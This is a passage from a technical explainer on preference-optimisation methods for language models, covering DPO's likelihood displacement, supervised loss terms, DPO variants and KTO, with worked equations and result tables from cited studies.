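The most serious result came from an experiment similar to the medical chatbot's refusal training. The researchers used DPO solely to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts. Before training each model, they sampled two of its responses to each prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70 per cent of prompts both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

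Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models caused no displacement. That fits the similarity explanation, but dissimilar pairs can evidently cause a different problem, since Wang and colleagues found, as described earlier, that pairs from two different sources can teach superficial differences.

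### Unequal pushes on the two probabilities

A different explanation is that the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses change at different speeds. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) analysed the gradient of the DPO loss as a vector field, which shows how strongly and in which direction the two probabilities are pushed at every combination of their values. They conclude that DPO reduces the probability of rejected responses faster than it increases that of preferred ones.

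The asymmetry follows from the logarithms in the loss. A small change in log π equals the change in π divided by π, so the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability has size β σ(−m)/π_θ(y_w|x) for the preferred response and β σ(−m)/π_θ(y_l|x) for the rejected one. The slope is steeper for the less probable response. In the worked pair, the slope for the rejected response is about 7 times as steep as the slope for the preferred one at the start, and about 3.6 billion times as steep when the log-probabilities reach −45 for the preferred response and −67 for the rejected one.

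This argument about the loss helps to explain why DPO widens most margins by suppressing the rejected response, but it cannot explain likelihood displacement on its own. The slope for the preferred response may be gentle, but it always favours an increase, so a model that could set each probability independently would never lower that response's probability. Moreover, training adjusts parameters, and the parameter gradient weights the two log-probabilities equally. The unequal slopes can make the upward push on the preferred response ineffective, but its probability falls only if the two responses interact in some way.

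*3D-Properties* (2024) tested a direct correction for the imbalance by setting β to 0.1 for the preferred response and 0.08 for the rejected one. The four reported scores for mathematical reasoning were 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary DPO. The adjustment was small, so it is hard to tell from these results how much the imbalance matters. The paper's account of the pattern matches that of Feng and colleagues, and it lists a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses as one of three properties of DPO.

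### Pushing down text that is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland base their explanation on the softmax. When training pushes down one token, it also raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable token gains most. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*, and it is strongest when the token being pushed down is already improbable.

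Suppose the next token can be A, B, C or D, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. One large training step to make D less likely lowers its score by 0.99 and raises the scores of A, B and C by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. A's probability rises by 0.10, and most of that comes from B and C because D started with only 0.01. A step of the same size against A instead would lower its probability from 0.70 to 0.60 and make B, C and D all more likely.

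To look for this effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they measured at intervals the log-probability of the two training responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of each, answers to other questions and random sentences. All of these became less probable during DPO. They found that the probability had moved to the tokens that the model considered most likely at each position in the preferred response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data, a faster rise than SFT had produced for the preferred responses themselves (from −130 to −90).

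These top tokens are the ones the model already favoured, and they need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images and text, also attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well but whose gradient DPO does not reduce enough. The placeholder responses in the previous section fit this description, which is another reason to avoid them.

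The simple version of the argument leaves out the push on the preferred response. If both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the two pushes act on the same set of scores. Pushing B up lowers every token's score in proportion to its probability, and pushing D down raises every token's score by the same amount. These side effects cancel, leaving B's score up by 1, D's down by 1 and the rest unchanged. Squeezing therefore cannot explain the one-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, so similarity between unembeddings must explain them. Longer responses diverge after a few tokens, so the pushes act on different sets of scores and their side effects need not cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when both pushes and whole sequences are considered.

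The refusal experiment is also evidence that squeezing is not a complete explanation. Squeezing should be worst when the rejected text is improbable. The models had sampled the rejected refusals themselves, so the refusals were not improbable, yet displacement was severe. But similarity between paired responses does not by itself explain why random sentences and answers to other questions should also lose probability. Similarity probably dominates when a model generates both responses, and squeezing when the rejected response comes from elsewhere and the model assigns it low probability.

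### Reducing the push on unlikely rejected responses

If pushing down unlikely text does the damage, weakening that push should limit it. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate g between 0 and 1. With ρ_w and ρ_l for the two log-ratios, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[ρ_w − g ρ_l]), with g = σ(α(s − τ))

Here s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, τ is a threshold of 0.10, and α = 50 makes the transition sharp. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and uses a threshold of 0.005. Training treats g as a constant at each step, so it cannot reduce the loss by changing the gate.

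If the rejected response in the worked pair has 40 tokens, a log-probability of −67 corresponds to a mean token probability of 0.19. The gate is then 0.99 and has almost no effect. At −100 the mean is 0.08 and the gate falls to 0.29, so the push on the rejected response has less than a third of its usual weight relative to the push on the preferred one. The gate also makes the margin grow more slowly, so the preferred response's gradient fades later. While g is below 1, the constant c changes the margin by βc(1 − g), so lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount increases the loss instead of leaving it unchanged.

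Mouiche and Bahi compared methods on Pythia-410M, a small model, using about 5,000 pairs of dialogue data. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the model after SFT. "Unrelated" covers answers to other questions, random sentences and scrambled text.

| Method | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after SFT on both responses | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
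| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, mean probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gating, which weakens the push on improbable text, reversed the fall in the probability of preferred responses and greatly reduced the loss of probability elsewhere. Cal-DPO achieved nearly the same without a gate by pulling each implicit reward towards a fixed target. This suggests that fixing the absolute level of the rewards can be as effective as gating.

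The size of the problem varied widely across models and datasets. Under ordinary DPO, preferred responses lost 6.24 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and only 0.06 on LLaMA-7B when both were trained on the same dialogue data, but gained 1.13 on LLaMA-7B when it was trained on UltraFeedback. With Gate-DPO, they gained in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The paper's figures are not entirely stable, since it gives the DPO baseline for the same small model and training budget as −11.90 in one place and −4.84 in its tests of different thresholds.

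There is much less evidence that gating improves what the models write. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared outputs on 30 prompts, choosing the one closer in meaning to a reference answer. Gated versions won between 52.0 and 68.7 per cent of the time, but with 30 prompts, 52.0 per cent is less than one prompt above an even split. Outputs from both DPO and Gate-DPO often fell into repetitive loops. Mouiche and Bahi leave human judgements and standard benchmarks to future work.

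### When a fall in likelihood is harmless or useful

A preference label records only that one response is better than the other in its pair. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that the model should forget both responses if both are poor and imitate both if both are good. The preference label is the same in each case. Viano and colleagues add the size of the quality gap to the loss, which makes the comparison more informative, but the gap also cannot distinguish two excellent answers from two bad ones.

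The exact solution of the DPO objective can also require a preferred response to lose probability. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. B would be preferred to A, but the best policy lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.29 because it gives more probability to C, which has the highest reward. A method that never let a preferred response lose probability would miss this optimum.

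Whether the falls seen in practice are useful in this way depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* when the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* when it goes to much worse ones. Some of their one-token cases were benign, such as a shift from "Yes" to "Yes" with a space in front. They also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may frequently be harmless there. The Olmo 3 results described earlier fit this view, since responses that were no longer worth imitating still helped when used as the preferred response in a pair.

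Ren and Sutherland's measurements are less reassuring, because ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred responses lost probability faster than the originals. They should have gained if probability had moved to equally good paraphrases. The test covers only a few possible paraphrases, and others may have gained. Still, the large gain for the most likely tokens looks more like the model strengthening its existing tendencies than finding better answers. In the refusal experiment, probability clearly moved towards compliance, since the models complied with prompts they had previously refused.

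A fall in the preferred response's likelihood is also a poor guide to quality on its own. Ren and Sutherland tried SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable when DPO pushed them down. Before DPO, this model won 47 per cent of comparisons with a model trained the usual way, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO on each model, it won 69 per cent, or 60 per cent with Claude as the judge. Mouiche and Bahi tried the same method, but their table shows that the likelihood of the preferred responses fell as far as under ordinary DPO. The two experiments differ, but they suggest that protecting the likelihood of other plausible responses can matter more than protecting that of the preferred one.

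A fall in the probability of a preferred response may be acceptable if both responses in the pair are poor, but this reasoning does not apply to positive-only examples whose quality the team has checked. If a doctor's answer becomes 148 times less probable, the model may have switched to an equally correct wording or to the wrong dose. The team can find out which only by sampling new answers and checking the doses.

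## Adding a supervised loss to the pairwise loss

A supervised term gives positive-only examples a place in the DPO objective, and it opposes the fall in preferred responses' likelihood. Each kind of record then has its own loss:

Preference pair: L = −log σ(m) − λ log π_θ(y_w|x)

Positive-only example: L = −λ log π_θ(y|x)

The constant λ sets the strength of the imitation. In the medical chatbot example, a refusal pair adds both terms to the loss, while a doctor's answer adds only the NLL, because the NLL needs no rejected response.

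The new term also separates outcomes that have the same DPO loss. In the earlier worked pair, the preferred response could end at a log-probability of −35 or −60 with the same DPO loss of 0.127. If that response has 40 tokens and the NLL is averaged per token with λ = 1, the total loss is 1.00 at −35 and 1.63 at −60.

### How hard each term pulls

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) decomposes DPO into an upward push on the preferred response's probability and a downward push on the rejected response's, both with the same weight. Changing β therefore changes both pushes together, whereas adding a supervised loss on the preferred response strengthens only the upward push. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight starts at 0.05, while the supervised weight depends on whether the software sums or averages the log-probabilities over the response.

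| Supervised term, λ = 1 | Weight | Compared with DPO's 0.05 | λ for an equal pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 1 | 20 times as strong | 0.05 |
| Averaged over 20 tokens | 0.05 | Equal | 1 |
| Averaged over 200 tokens | 0.005 | One tenth as strong | 10 |

In general, the two pulls start out equal when λ is β/2 for a summed term, or β/2 times the number of tokens for an averaged one. A value of λ copied from another project therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whether the term was summed or averaged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends weights of 1.0 for both losses in Hugging Face's training library, but equal weights do not produce equal pulls. *RBTACT* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets λ to 0.1 for preferred responses that average 65 tokens. Its formula sums the log-probabilities, so with β = 0.1 the supervised pull would start at twice DPO's.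 If the software averaged them instead, the supervised pull would start at about one thirty-second of DPO's.

The balance between the two losses also shifts during training, because DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows while the supervised weight stays constant. For a 200-token response with an averaged NLL and λ = 1, the two weights are equal at a margin of 2.94, and the supervised weight is larger above that. The supervised gradient fades only when the model is almost certain of each token.

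The number of positive-only examples also matters. Suppose a batch has nineteen of them for every pair, as in AMD's data for Instella-MoE, and the software adds up all the records' losses. With 200-token responses and an averaged NLL, the nineteen examples have a combined weight of 0.095, against DPO's weight of 0.05 on the preferred response. With a summed NLL, their combined weight is 19, or 380 times DPO's. These totals are only a rough guide because different responses push the parameters in different directions, but they show how easily a mixed batch can turn into ordinary SFT with a slight preference signal. A developer can calculate λ for the intended balance, then try nearby values and check the model's answers.

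### Evidence from reasoning problems

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of the added term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and sampled 30 worked solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The loss was DPO with β = 0.1 plus the NLL of the correct solution, averaged over its tokens, with a coefficient of 1. They repeated the procedure on multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH). The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly after one round.

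| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus NLL | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Sampling new solutions from the improved model and training again raised the GSM8K score to 81.6 per cent after four rounds. On GSM8K, training with DPO alone made the correct solutions less probable, while adding the NLL term made them more probable.

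By the calculation above, the supervised term had only a tenth of DPO's initial pull on a 200-token solution, so the size of its effect is surprising. One likely explanation is that both solutions in a pair came from the same model and shared much of their text, so DPO's upward and downward pushes largely cancelled. Nothing cancels the supervised term, which also keeps its weight after DPO's has faded.

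When Pang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct solutions alone, the probability of incorrect solutions rose almost as much as that of correct ones. In the chatbot example, training the model to imitate a doctor's answer could therefore also make a similar answer with the wrong dose more likely.

These results may not carry over to every dataset. Pang and colleagues caution that the model itself generated nearly all their training text, and that the NLL term may be unnecessary when responses come from other sources. Falling likelihood may also be tolerable. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a variant of DPO improved over repeated rounds even as both responses lost probability. The paper still adds an NLL term, on the grounds that such rapid changes in the model's output could make training unstable.

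The published procedure does not use positive-only examples. If all the sampled solutions to a problem are correct, none can serve as the rejected example, so the problem is dropped. On the science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model made too few mistakes as it improved. The NLL term could have been applied to the discarded correct solutions, but the team did not try this.

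### DPO-Positive, ORPO and CPO

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, put the correction inside the pairwise loss. Their method, DPO-Positive, penalises the model only when the preferred response has become less probable than it was under the reference model. With ρ_w and ρ_l for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[ρ_w − ρ_l − λ max(0, −ρ_w)])

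When ρ_w is zero or positive, this is ordinary DPO. When ρ_w is negative, the expression in square brackets becomes (1 + λ)ρ_w − ρ_l, so the push on the preferred response is 1 + λ times as strong as the push on the rejected one. In the worked pair, after the log-probabilities have moved to −45 and −67, ordinary DPO gives both responses a weight of 0.012, while DPO-Positive with λ = 5 gives the preferred response a weight of 0.37 and the rejected one 0.06. Unlike an NLL term, the penalty disappears once the preferred response is back at its starting probability, so it does not push the model to imitate that response any further.

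Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from the SFT loss and add a preference term to it:

L = L_SFT − λ log σ(log[odds(y_w|x)/odds(y_l|x)]), with odds = p/(1 − p)

Here p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If both responses in the worked pair have 40 tokens, p is 0.37 for the preferred response and 0.35 for the rejected one. The corresponding odds are 0.58 and 0.54, and the preference term is 0.655 before it is multiplied by λ. ORPO has no reference model and combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Its λ multiplies the preference term, so a larger λ means relatively less imitation, which is the reverse of the convention above.

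Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) for machine translation. They remove the reference model from the DPO loss and add the NLL of the preferred translation:

L = −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x)) − log π_θ(y_w|x)

For the worked pair with β = 0.1, the preference term has an initial weight of 0.045 and the NLL term a weight of 1, so the formula as written weights imitation 22 times as heavily as preference. Removing the reference model saves memory and computation, but it also removes the anchor that DPO inherits from the KL penalty, and the NLL term has to take its place.

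### Mixed Preference Optimization

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) encountered a practical form of the likelihood problem in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They trained InternVL2-8B, a model that takes images and text, on questions that require multi-step reasoning about a picture. After DPO, 16.4 per cent of its step-by-step responses were gibberish or repetitive text from which no answer could be extracted. Adding an SFT term to the loss reduced this to 0.4 per cent.

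Their own method, Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), adds three losses:

L = 0.8 L_DPO + 0.2 L_quality + L_NLL

The quality loss comes from an existing method called BCO. It scores each response separately, pushing a good response's implicit reward above a moving average of past rewards and a bad one's below it. With β = 0.1, a 300-token preferred response and a moving average of zero, the initial weights on that response are 0.04 from the pairwise loss, 0.01 from the quality loss and 0.0033 from the NLL. The NLL has the smallest weight despite having the largest coefficient because it is averaged over tokens. But it still matters. When its coefficient was reduced from 1 to 0.01, the model did worse with step-by-step reasoning than with direct answers.

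The team added the SFT term to five methods, using the training questions from M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions about images. The table gives accuracy on M3CoT with step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | Without SFT term | With SFT term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.7 | 78.9 |
| RobustDPO (corrects for mislabelled pairs) | 74.2 | 78.0 |
| AOT (compares whole distributions of rewards) | 76.0 | 78.0 |
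| BCO | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| cDPO (also allows for mislabelled pairs) | 76.8 | 74.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the SFT term is a key component for step-by-step reasoning. Their figures support this for DPO, but adding the term did not improve BCO and made cDPO worse. DPO combined with BCO reached 78.5 without the SFT term, and the full MPO loss, which includes it, reached 79.1. The quality loss (BCO) evidently provided most of the same benefit, probably because it also constrains the absolute level of each response's reward.

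In training on the full dataset of about 3 million pairs, MPO was not clearly better than DPO with an SFT term. It scored higher on two mathematics benchmarks (67.0 against 66.4, and 25.7 against 23.4) but lower on M3CoT (79.2 against 80.4).

ORPO scored 73.9 with step-by-step reasoning in the M3CoT comparison, 5 points below DPO with an SFT term. The researchers take this as evidence for keeping a frozen reference model. However, ORPO also differs from DPO in its preference term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference model.

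As published, none of the methods in this section can use a record without a rejected response. Most would need only a small extension to do so, because the supervised loss is still defined for such a record.

| Method | Reference model | Terms that remain without a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO plus NLL | Yes | NLL |
| DPO-Positive | Yes | None |
| ORPO | No | NLL |
| CPO | No | NLL |
| MPO | Yes | NLL and the part of the quality loss for good responses |

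### One training stage or two

Many developers already train on both losses, but one after the other. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that this is sub-optimal because the model gradually forgets the first stage during the second. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, with an SFT loss of θ² and a preference loss of (θ − 1)². SFT moves θ to 0, and preference training then moves it to 1, where the total loss is 1. Minimising the sum directly gives θ = 0.5 and a total loss of 0.5.

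In this example, a developer could also reach 0.5 by stopping the second stage halfway. Real DPO runs are usually short and use a reference model to limit drift, so training in two stages may do only modest harm in practice. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports forgetting of about 2 per cent in this case on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and classes it as low. Fernando and colleagues report that their joint method outperforms sequential training with similar compute.

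PAFT, which Pentyala, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, runs SFT and preference training in parallel on separate copies of the pre-trained model, each with its own data, and then merges the two sets of parameter changes. Neither stage can overwrite the other during training, but the changes can still conflict when merged. To reduce these conflicts, PAFT makes the SFT changes sparse, so that most parameters in the SFT copy keep their original values. This design suits mixed datasets because the SFT copy needs only good responses.

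A team can also run SFT first and keep a supervised term during DPO. Wu and colleagues did this to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comment on scientific papers. They used 13,300 single comments for SFT, then 21,822 pairs for DPO, ranked by whether the papers' authors had acted on each comment. Human raters scored the final model's comments 3.46 out of 5 for how actionable they were, compared with 3.28 after SFT alone. Wu and colleagues added the supervised term to keep the model's comments on the intended aspect of the paper. They do not report a run without it, so its share of the gain is unknown.

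Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, compared the options more systematically. They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on preference pairs for six properties of computer code. Their joint loss changes its own balance:

L = α L_DPO + (1 − α) L_SFT

Here α is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the SFT loss should dominate while the response is unlikely under the model, and DPO should take over later. The timing again depends on whether the SFT loss is summed or averaged over tokens. With β = 0.1 and DPO's initial weight of 0.05, a summed SFT loss has the larger gradient until α reaches 0.95. If the SFT loss is averaged over 200 tokens, DPO has the larger gradient from about α = 0.09.

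The table shows the percentage of 500 test problems for which at least one of five generated programs passed every test. For the efficiency columns, the program also had to be more efficient than a baseline solution.

| Model | Correct: SFT | Correct: SFT then DPO | Correct: joint | Efficient: SFT | Efficient: SFT then DPO | Efficient: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
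| DeepSeek 1.3B | 9.6 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 14.8 | 14.6 | 11.8 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 22.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 17.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 27.0 | 25.8 | 24.8 | 18.4 | 18.8 | 19.2 |

For correctness, neither combination beat SFT on any model. For efficiency, Yin and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by DPO is the best existing strategy. It beat SFT on four models, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two problems out of 500, and it did 2.6 points worse on Magicoder.

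The joint loss beat the two-stage method in 14 of 18 comparisons across efficiency, simplicity and conciseness. It was also faster, taking 219 minutes on the correctness data compared with 344 for the two-stage method, although SFT alone took 122.

Pang and colleagues found a larger advantage for joint training on GSM8K, where it scored 73.1 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent for SFT followed by DPO. Starting joint training from the SFT model did not change the score. In both studies, however, the SFT data consisted of preferred responses from the preference pairs, so neither study tested a dataset in which the good answers and the comparisons covered different prompts.

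### Imitating mediocre answers

An NLL term rewards the model for reproducing the given response, even if the model could write a better one. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If B is the only demonstration, perfect imitation gives a reward of 0.1. This is above the reference model's average of 0.07, but the best policy averages 0.135 because it gives more probability to C. This matters for data like Olmo 3's, where an NLL term would train the model to imitate preferred responses that were no longer worth imitating.

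Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, defend imitation as protection against what the comparisons leave unknown. They imagine an adversary who chooses the reward function. It must fit the recorded comparisons reasonably well, but otherwise it gives the policy's responses as little reward as possible relative to a baseline response y_b. The policy should do well even against this adversary. With L_pairs for the loss on the comparisons and η for the strength of the adversary, the policy maximises and the adversary minimises

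η{E[r(x, y)] − r(x, y_b) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)} + L_pairs(r)

Under mild conditions, the order in which the policy and reward function are chosen does not matter, so the policy can be optimised for a fixed reward function. From the derivation of DPO, the best policy makes E[r] − β KL equal to β log Z(x). The reward of the baseline response is β times its log-ratio, plus β log Z(x). Subtracting this reward from β log Z(x) cancels Z(x) and leaves −β log[π(y_b|x)/π_ref(y_b|x)]. This is β times the NLL of the baseline response plus a constant, so the objective becomes DPO plus an NLL term with λ = ηβ.

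With enough comparisons, the trained model is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy whose responses the comparisons cover well, and the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The guarantee does not extend to better answers outside that coverage. Liu and colleagues also report better results than DPO on two standard chat benchmarks when they added the supervised loss in training two 7-billion-parameter models.

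The two sides of this disagreement use almost the same toy example. Liu and colleagues consider responses a, b and c with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which a beats b. The reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. DPO can reduce its loss to zero with probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which lowers the average reward from 0.675 to 0.5. An NLL term on a prevents this. Yin and colleagues also describe a policy that moves probability to a third response outside the comparison, but point out that for properties such as efficiency this response may be better than the preferred one, in which case imitation would stop the model from finding it. Whether the NLL term helps therefore depends on whether the responses that gain probability under DPO are better or worse than the demonstrations.

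Choosing which responses to imitate can reduce the conflict. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the baseline can be either the preferred responses or the initial model's own output, as long as the comparisons cover it well. Pang and colleagues found that SFT on the model's own correct solutions scored 65.2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 63.5 per cent for SFT on the dataset's human-written solutions.

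In the medical chatbot example, the preferred refusals are only the better of two samples, while doctors wrote the positive-only answers with care. A single λ would give the supervised loss the same weight on both. The team could instead use a small λ on the refusals, just large enough to stop their likelihood from falling, and a larger one on the doctors' answers. But the guarantee would not extend to the doctors' answers, because the comparisons contain no ordinary medical questions.

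## Scoring each response on its own

A pointwise loss gives each labelled response its own term. It compares the response's implicit reward with a baseline instead of with the reward of a paired response, so preference training can use a doctor's answer labelled good, or a user-reported answer labelled bad, without a second answer to the same prompt. The baseline replaces the β log Z(x) term, which the implicit reward leaves out. Pointwise methods differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline and which labels they accept.

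### The value function in KTO

The best-known pointwise method is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). It borrows from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Tversky and Kahneman proposed this value function for monetary gambles:

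v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for a gain, and −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss

Their median values were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these, a $100 gain has a value of about 58 and a $100 loss has a value of about −129.

In KTO the outcome is the log-ratio ρ of a response. The exponent made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function, which also flattens out in both directions:

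Good response: v = λ_D σ(β(ρ − z₀))

Bad response: v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − ρ))

The subscripts stand for desirable and undesirable. The loss is λ_D − v for a good response and λ_U − v for a bad one. Writing d for ρ − z₀ and λ for whichever weight applies, the gradient for a good response is

∇L = −λβ σ(βd) σ(−βd) ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

The sign reverses for a bad response. DPO's weight is largest when the model ranks the worse response in a pair far above the better one. KTO's weight is largest when a response is at the baseline and shrinks on both sides, so a good response that the model has come to consider very unlikely has almost no influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled records, but acknowledge that KTO could also ignore difficult records that the model needs to learn from.

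### How a batch supplies the baseline

Ethayarajh and colleagues define z₀ as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses to the prompt. For the best policy, this choice removes the partition function. The derivation of DPO gave βρ = r(x, y) − β log Z(x). Averaging both sides over the policy's responses gives βz₀ = E[r] − β log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other leaves

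β(ρ − z₀) = r(x, y) − E[r]

Each response's score is its reward minus the average reward of the model's own answers to the same question. That average replaces the rejected response.

Computing z₀ this way would mean sampling from the model throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the next record's response, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Suppose a batch holds four medical questions, and the log-ratios of the mismatched answers are 3, −1, 4 and 2. Then z₀ is 2 for all four records, and a doctor's answer with a log-ratio of 10 is 8 above the baseline. The estimate requires an extra pass through the model and at least two records. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matching responses because people often chose them for being especially good or bad, so their log-ratios are unrepresentative.

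The batch estimate is biased, as Ethayarajh and colleagues say, and it also loses the cancellation. In the earlier example, the exact z₀ under the best policy is about 0.1 for the easy question and 4.6 for the hard one. A batch that contains both questions gives them the same z₀, so the estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

z₀ is meant to stop the model from making good responses more likely in a blunt way, such as by raising the probability of doctor-like text after every prompt. If the model does that, the mismatched answers also become more likely, z₀ rises, and the loss does not improve. However, KTO treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so z₀ changes only the size of each response's gradient and never its direction. A rising z₀ therefore shifts training towards the good responses. With β = 0.1, raising z₀ from 0 to 30 increases the weight on a good response with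 a log-ratio of 40 from 0.0018 to 0.020, and reduces the weight on a bad response with a log-ratio of −10 from 0.020 to 0.0018.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested these choices by training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass over UltraFeedback. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and AlpacaEval 2 gives a win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

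| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond SFT | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with −log σ in place of 1 − σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

Removing KTO's baseline lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH by about 4 points, but this version still beat DPO on both. Changing the loss to DPO's logarithmic shape lowered scores much more. Evidently, most of KTO's advantage here came from giving little weight to responses far below the baseline, and the baseline itself mattered less.

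If SFT has already covered the good responses and the resulting model is the reference, the estimate of z₀ soon approaches zero, so a developer can set z₀ to zero and skip the computation. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary when there was no SFT stage or when SFT used other data.

### Unequal numbers of good and bad responses

KTO balances the two classes through λ_D and λ_U. With n_D good records and n_U bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

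1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 1.5

The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to good and bad records respectively. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends setting them so that the ratio of the good records' total weight to the bad records' total weight is between 1 and 1.5. If there are ten bad records for every good one and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. This range comes from experiments, and the best ratio within it varied by dataset. A ratio of 4/3 worked best on a mixture of three human-feedback datasets, while a ratio of 1 worked best on UltraFeedback. The paper suggests that a ratio below 1 may be better for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing excellent ones.

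*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tests KTO on unbalanced data by randomly discarding up to 90 per cent of the good responses and keeping all the bad ones. With λ_D, the weight on good responses, set to 13.33, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the remaining data still beat its DPO counterpart, as judged by GPT-4. Most of the bad responses no longer had a matching good response, so KTO's result did not depend on pairs left in the data.

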